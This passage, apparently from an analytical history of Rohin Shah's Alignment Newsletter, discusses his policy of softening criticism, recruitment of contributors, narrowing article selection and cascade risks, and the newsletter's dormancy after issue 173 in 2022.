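His other reason was that his criticisms were often too strong or rested on a misunderstanding. He predicted that if he had a negative impression of some work, there was about a 90% chance he would think better of it after talking to the authors. He expected the same of anyone who wrote summaries, because authors have intuitions about why their approach will be useful that they don't include in the paper. He still thought so in 2021, when he wrote that talking to the authors almost always raised his opinion of a paper he felt lukewarm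 about.

If that figure is right, his first impressions were probably too harsh, and he was right to soften them before publishing. But it only predicts which way his opinion would move, not how far it would move or whether the later opinion would be more accurate. Authors know more about their work than anyone else, but they want people to like it, and it is hard to stay critical of someone's project while they are explaining it to you. Talking to them could therefore bring back some of the positive lean that his opinions were meant to correct.

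Shah admitted that the policy had drawbacks. Because he wasn't saying everything he believed, he was more likely to say false things by accident or leave readers with the wrong impression, and he accepted this as a real loss. The policy also kept some disagreement out of the newsletter, and disagreement is one of the main ways a field makes progress. This troubled him less because the disagreement could happen elsewhere, and he usually expressed his stronger objections on the Alignment Forum, in emails, in person or in CHAI's private version of the newsletter. He thought the policy probably reduced his readership too, since arguments are more fun to read than dry summaries, but he didn't know whether that was good or bad.

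Saying that disagreement could happen elsewhere is a better answer for insiders than for ordinary subscribers, most of whom could not see the private version or Shah's emails. The Alignment Forum was open to them, but a month later Shah explained why he found taking part there discouraging. The policy also reduces the risk of only one kind of cascade, in which the field wrongly dismisses a paper because Shah did. If he kept quiet about a serious flaw, readers could more easily come to share too high an opinion of the work.

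The policy may have contributed to the silence that puzzled Shah. The reader who suggested separate posts for important papers thought the policy was sensible for a newsletter, but said it made them less likely to feel an urgent need to correct something.

### Shah's verdict

Shah concluded that the newsletter was probably worth the time spent on it. He thought the reputational effects alone would not have justified his own hours, even without counting those of Ngo and Hendrycks. But enough people in the field had thanked him that he thought they must be getting something from it. His best guess was that they were getting a lot, though he could not explain well what it was. He also saw a "non-negligible chance" that he would conclude the opposite if he understood what each reader was getting out of it.

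The thanks are good evidence that some researchers valued the newsletter, but much weaker evidence that it was worth two research projects, because thanking someone takes almost no effort and people who got little from the newsletter had no reason to write. Shah's uncertainty was therefore appropriate. He was less careful four months later, when he told prospective contributors simply that the work was "impactful" and referred them to the review for more.

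In the same post he explained that he had been spending less time on the newsletter, and that it was coming out every other week, because other work now seemed more important. This is consistent with his verdict, since a newsletter can be worth writing even if an extra hour is better spent on research.

Shah was no more certain in 2021, and he did not estimate the hours again or attempt a new comparison of costs and benefits.

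## How the team and the choice of articles changed

In 2019 Shah thought the newsletter was probably worth the 15 hours he spent on each issue, but he did not expect to keep up with the field in that time. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, he wrote that the amount of writing he wanted to cover had grown a lot in a year, especially since the launch of the Alignment Forum, and that he expected it to keep growing.

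### Plans for a growing literature

Ngo and Hendrycks had already taken over some of the summarizing. Shah doubted that he could rely on this kind of help in the long term, because he would have to coordinate the writers and maintain the quality of their work. He considered paying summarizers, which might attract people with more time and so keep the team small. He also considered letting anyone submit a summary of something they had read while he wrote the opinion, since fixing a summary might be easier than writing one. Or he could write good guides for new summarizers, so that each took less of his time.

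He preferred to do none of this and summarize a smaller share of the research. Issues were already so long that people probably didn't read them in full, so extra summaries would mostly benefit the database. He wanted the database to be fairly comprehensive, but didn't think that justified the extra work. He planned to keep adding links to papers he hadn't read. He thought he might change his mind if he better understood how the newsletter helped technical researchers.

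Finding papers had also become harder. Arxiv Sanity, a website for filtering new papers, had been Shah's main source of academic work, but it had more or less stopped working for him. Twitter increasingly showed him attention-grabbing posts instead of research. One reader suggested making a Twitter list of people who post about relevant papers and reading it in chronological order, and Shah thought he might try this. Otherwise he might summarize academic papers that interested him even if they weren't recent.

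One reader saw significant value in an open, exhaustive database of AI safety research, but wondered whether DeepMind or OpenAI already kept one in-house. Shah was 95% confident that nobody did. He agreed that such a database would be valuable, but thought a full-time researcher like him should spend the time on research instead.

Another comment proposed creating a small publishing organization to produce the newsletter, or housing it in an existing one. The commenter thought editing it could be, or soon become, a full-time job. A grant could pay for this, or subscriptions could, as they did for Ben Thompson's newsletter Stratechery. The commenter preferred an independent organization because readers would worry less about spin from DeepMind or some other employer.

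Shah replied that an organization had a high fixed cost and not much benefit, unless perhaps he was also paying writers and editors. He expected that if he worked on the newsletter full time, it would double in length and people would leave most of it unread. The commenter answered that a larger literature would at least take longer to sort through. Shah said he could usually decide in about five minutes whether to include something, and that the time went into reading and summarizing it. This is a good answer to the argument for producing more, but it doesn't address the point about independence.

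### The call for contributors

Cody Wild joined as a third writer soon after the 2019 review. By August, though, issues were coming out only every other week, and Shah had a backlog of over 100 articles he would probably have wanted to send out. In his call for contributors, Shah gave the field's growth as one reason. He was also more optimistic about his other work and found reading papers less useful than he had at the start.

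He also wanted the newsletter to reflect more than his own outlook, because he thought he would now do worse at an Ideological Turing Test. To pass this test, a person must state an opposing view so well that its supporters take them for one of their own.

Shah asked for people who were likely to write at least 20 summaries, including four in the first month so that he could train them. He also invited experts in topics the newsletter rarely covered, such as formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification), if they expected to summarize relevant papers for at least six months. Applicants had to write a sample summary and opinion, which he thought would take one to four hours. In return, they would practise analytical writing, learn from the papers and possibly get his feedback on AI safety. He might also pay them. He expected that he could get a grant for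 this, but thought there was a small chance that the paperwork and taxes would cancel out the time he saved.

He was also looking for a publisher to assemble each issue, send it out for proofreading and update the database, which took him about half an hour an issue. Ideally the publisher would also improve the design and handle publicity, bringing the work to one to three hours a week. So many people expressed interest that he added a note saying he would be "shocked" if none of them worked out. He called the arrangement experimental and gave it about an 80% chance of becoming long-term.

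CHAI described the new team on 28 September 2019. It had eight active summarizers, a formal application process and standardized norms, and everyone who helped could choose to be paid. Georg Arndt had taken over as publisher. Less than six months after saying he would rather cover less, Shah had adopted one of the ideas he had set aside, which was to pay summarizers.

### What became of the team

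In the 2021 review, Shah reported that the call had brought in six people, for a total of nine contributors besides himself. He thought the recruits had worked out great. They were even easier to train than he had expected, he spent less time on the newsletter, and it became weekly again. Most of them wrote a fair number of good summaries before effectively leaving. By April 2021, more than half of the nine had stopped writing summaries and the rest wrote them only occasionally, so Shah was still writing most of the content.

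Arndt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Sawyer Bernath, of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, handled publishing and organization so that Shah could still concentrate on writing.

The turnover is not surprising given what Shah had asked for. Six people writing 20 summaries each would produce 120, roughly enough to clear the backlog once. He had expected to need new contributors periodically but decided not to look for them. He asked readers to see this as a decision to end a successful programme because the newsletter had moved towards a different style. He was still happy to take on anyone who could commit to about 20 summaries.

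The numbering of the issues supports his claim about the schedule. In 2021 Shah was confused that he was on issue 145 instead of 157, because he had forgotten the slow summer of 2019. He knew he had skipped a couple of weeks. The other ten missing issues correspond to about 20 weeks of publishing every two weeks, so the slow period probably lasted a little longer than the summer, and afterwards an issue must have come out nearly every week.

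Shah thought the new contributors were probably the reason the newsletter took him less time. But he was also summarizing fewer articles per issue and no longer did the publishing, and both changes would have saved time even without the contributors. These changes may explain why the newsletter could stay weekly after most of the new contributors had stopped writing.

There is less evidence that the programme made the newsletter's opinions more diverse. Shah did not mention this when he listed what had gone well, and he now described a shift towards "a newsletter about my views". Contributions did not stop altogether. In issue 167, later in 2021, Hendrycks summarized one of the highlights, a paper listing open problems in making machine learning safe. He had co-written the paper, so the summary was not independent.

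### Summaries that explain

By 2021 Shah had moved from writing what he called "advertisements" towards writing "explanations". An advertisement states only the problem and the results, while an explanation also gives the key insights that made the results possible, defines the jargon and adds examples. Individual summaries probably became longer, but there were fewer of them, so he thought the length of an issue was probably similar.

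Shah's three sentences on voting theory in the first issue were close to an advertisement. An entry in issue 149, which came out about a month after the 2021 review, shows what he meant by an explanation. It covers a paper by Zhangjie Cao, Minae Kwon and colleagues on retraining a robot for a new task. Shah starts with a robot that passes a person on the right. If we want it to pass on the left but can only change its path a little at a time, at some point the path will run straight into the person.

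Shah then uses this picture to explain the paper's central term, "homotopy classes". Two tasks are in different classes if, roughly, no series of small changes leads from one path to the other without passing through a disastrous one. Retraining usually makes small changes to a neural network, so it is likely to get stuck in such cases. The paper's solution is to remove the penalty for crashing in a simulation, let the robot learn the new path, and then gradually restore the penalty. Shah questions whether small changes to a large network must produce small changes in behaviour. If the network chooses between left and right, a small change might flip the choice.

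Shah sometimes gave a whole issue to one topic. These topics included Cartesian frames (a mathematical way of dividing the world into an agent and its environment), a forecast of AI timelines based on comparisons with biology, and the argument that AI might be safe by default. He wrote more of these issues over time, but decided to write somewhat fewer because of the 2021 survey.

### A narrower choice of articles

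Shah summarized fewer articles per issue in 2021 than in 2019, although more alignment research was coming out, because he had become more opinionated about what researchers needed to know. He could not have written longer summaries and still covered the same share of the growing field. He acknowledged that he chose articles partly by how well they agreed with his understanding of alignment. Other researchers would probably have picked quite a different set, especially of academic papers.

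He said this was because his views had settled. At the time of the 2019 review, he had been working in AI safety for a year and a half, and his views probably still seemed to change wildly every couple of months. Shortly afterwards, he arrived at a fairly firm framework and began to investigate details within it. As evidence, he cited a conversation from August 2019 that he still felt pretty good about in 2021, and he doubted that one from August 2018 would have held up for even a year.

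This was almost certainly AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, held on 6 August 2019. Shah guessed there was about a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, did nothing more to prevent it. He called the number extremely rough, and it did not take other researchers' opinions into account.

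The guess matters here because Shah could now use it when choosing articles. Shah's list of issues includes issue 80, "Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists", whose title closely matches what he had told AI Impacts. The list shows 95 forum comments on that issue, while most issues have fewer than five.

Shah concluded that the newsletter had become a worse overview of the field, though still a pretty good one, and that readers should not treat it as an evaluation of people's work. Even someone who deferred to him completely would be wrong to use it that way, because he often misjudged how important a piece of work was by his own standards. He also chose articles by how useful it would be for other researchers to learn about them. For example, incremental progress on learning from human feedback could be very important for the world without being worth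 every alignment researcher's attention.

### The editorial policy in issue 149

A couple of respondents to the 2021 survey asked Shah to clarify his editorial policy, which had drifted since the launch. He did so in issue 149, adding that he was describing his current practice, not committing to it.

He tried to summarize only "high quality" articles, meaning those with an idea the newsletter had not covered and decent evidence that the idea was true, useful or worth considering. He would therefore usually leave out a replication unless he had doubted the original result. He also looked for some plausible way the article could help an alignment researcher. Progress in machine learning qualified because understanding how AI develops should help people make it safe.

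At first Shah considered only a few subfields particularly relevant, especially reward learning, and tried to cover most of the good work in them. As he learned more, he became excited about many other subfields and could not keep up with them all. He therefore chose articles by quick intuitive judgment, and many good and relevant ones never got a summary. He still tried to cover almost every new high-quality article directly about alignment.

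In May Shah stressed that too many things interested him, whereas in April he had stressed that he knew more firmly what mattered. Both explanations can be true, and either would leave him covering a smaller share of the literature. The May explanation suggests that he mostly became more selective about work that was relevant to alignment but not directly about it, which is consistent with his remark about academic papers. But whether he agreed with an article could still affect whether he chose it, even in the core of the field, because he had to find its evidence convincing.

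### Whether selection made cascades more likely

In 2019 Shah thought the newsletter covered so much that no single mistaken idea was likely to spread through it, and he made room for views he disagreed with to reduce the risk further. By 2021 it covered fewer articles in more detail, and he chose them partly because he agreed with them. Readers also had less need to open the originals, where they might have noticed something he had missed. Most contributors had left, so fewer people could disagree with him in the newsletter. These changes weakened the newsletter's safeguards, but not the field's own alertness to information cascades, which Shah had relied on most.

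Telling readers about the selection only partly helps. Readers who know that Shah favours certain ideas can discount his opinion of a paper. But if the newsletter leaves out a paper they have never heard of, they may assume that nobody has made the opposing argument.

Shah still covered some opposing views at length. The clearest example is Yudkowsky's approach to AI safety, which Shah had named in 2019 as the most obvious "big" idea he might be turning people against. In issue 171 of the Alignment Newsletter, Shah summarized a debate with Ngo in which Yudkowsky argued that catastrophe is likely by default. Yudkowsky's reasoning was that only a system that plans powerfully towards a goal can have a large enough effect on the world, and that training selects for such planning without controlling the goal. Shah set out the argument step by step, along with Ngo's objections and Yudkowsky's answers.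 He then agreed that such planning is dangerous, but listed three reasons why he was still more optimistic.

Shah also gave a full issue to Cartesian frames, although in 2019 he had often skipped this kind of mathematical work, so he did not exclude everything outside his framework. The narrowing probably made a cascade somewhat more likely among people who relied on the newsletter, especially because of what it left out. The effect on the field depends on how many researchers relied on it, and Filan's 2022 survey suggests that most did not.

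### The hiatus and the newsletter's present status

By the time of the 2021 review, Shah had delegated publishing, was spending less time on the newsletter and was choosing its contents more narrowly, but he announced no plan in it to stop.

The newsletter then came out less often. Issue 145 appeared on 9 April 2021, and the audio version of issue 171 came out on 23 January 2022. That is 26 more issues in about 41 weeks, or roughly five every eight weeks. The audio version of issue 172 is dated 5 July, more than five months later.

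Shah apologized and said he had been really busy and had also lacked motivation because he was "a bit tired of writing" the newsletter. He intended to start again but could not realistically commit to a weekly schedule. Issue 172 contained only announcements whose deadlines had not yet passed, mostly job advertisements.

Issue 173 followed about two weeks later and was a full issue about recent language models from DeepMind. One entry covered Chinchilla, a model that outperformed one four times its size by training on four times as much data. The entry included a derivation of how model size and data should grow with computing power, which Shah told readers they could skip.

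By then he worked at DeepMind, which gives some support to the 2019 comment about independence. Chinchilla changed researchers' views on how to scale up models, so he had good reason to cover it whoever employed him. Still, the only safeguard readers could see was a note in each issue saying the views were his, not DeepMind's.

No issue after 173 seems to have appeared. In November 2025, Shah's list of issues still ended with that one, though it still called the newsletter weekly. Issue 173 was also still the podcast's latest episode in February 2026. On his forum profile in May 2026, Shah called himself a research scientist at Google DeepMind and the newsletter's creator, and his posts from 2025 were about research. The newsletter has been dormant since July 2022, but he does not appear to have announced that it has ended.

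Shah had wanted to avoid an ending like this because he thought it would make finding readers harder for the next newsletter. Apart Research still launched its own weekly digest in October 2022. In *Newsletter for alignment research* (2022), the organization noted that the Alignment Newsletter had produced only three episodes that year. It wanted to offer short updates on the past week because it thought existing newsletters concentrated on examining theory in depth.

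Apart also listed the risk that had worried Shah. If its newsletter stopped, other people might not start a new one because Apart's had once existed. Apart promised to announce publicly if the newsletter ended, so that someone else could take over.
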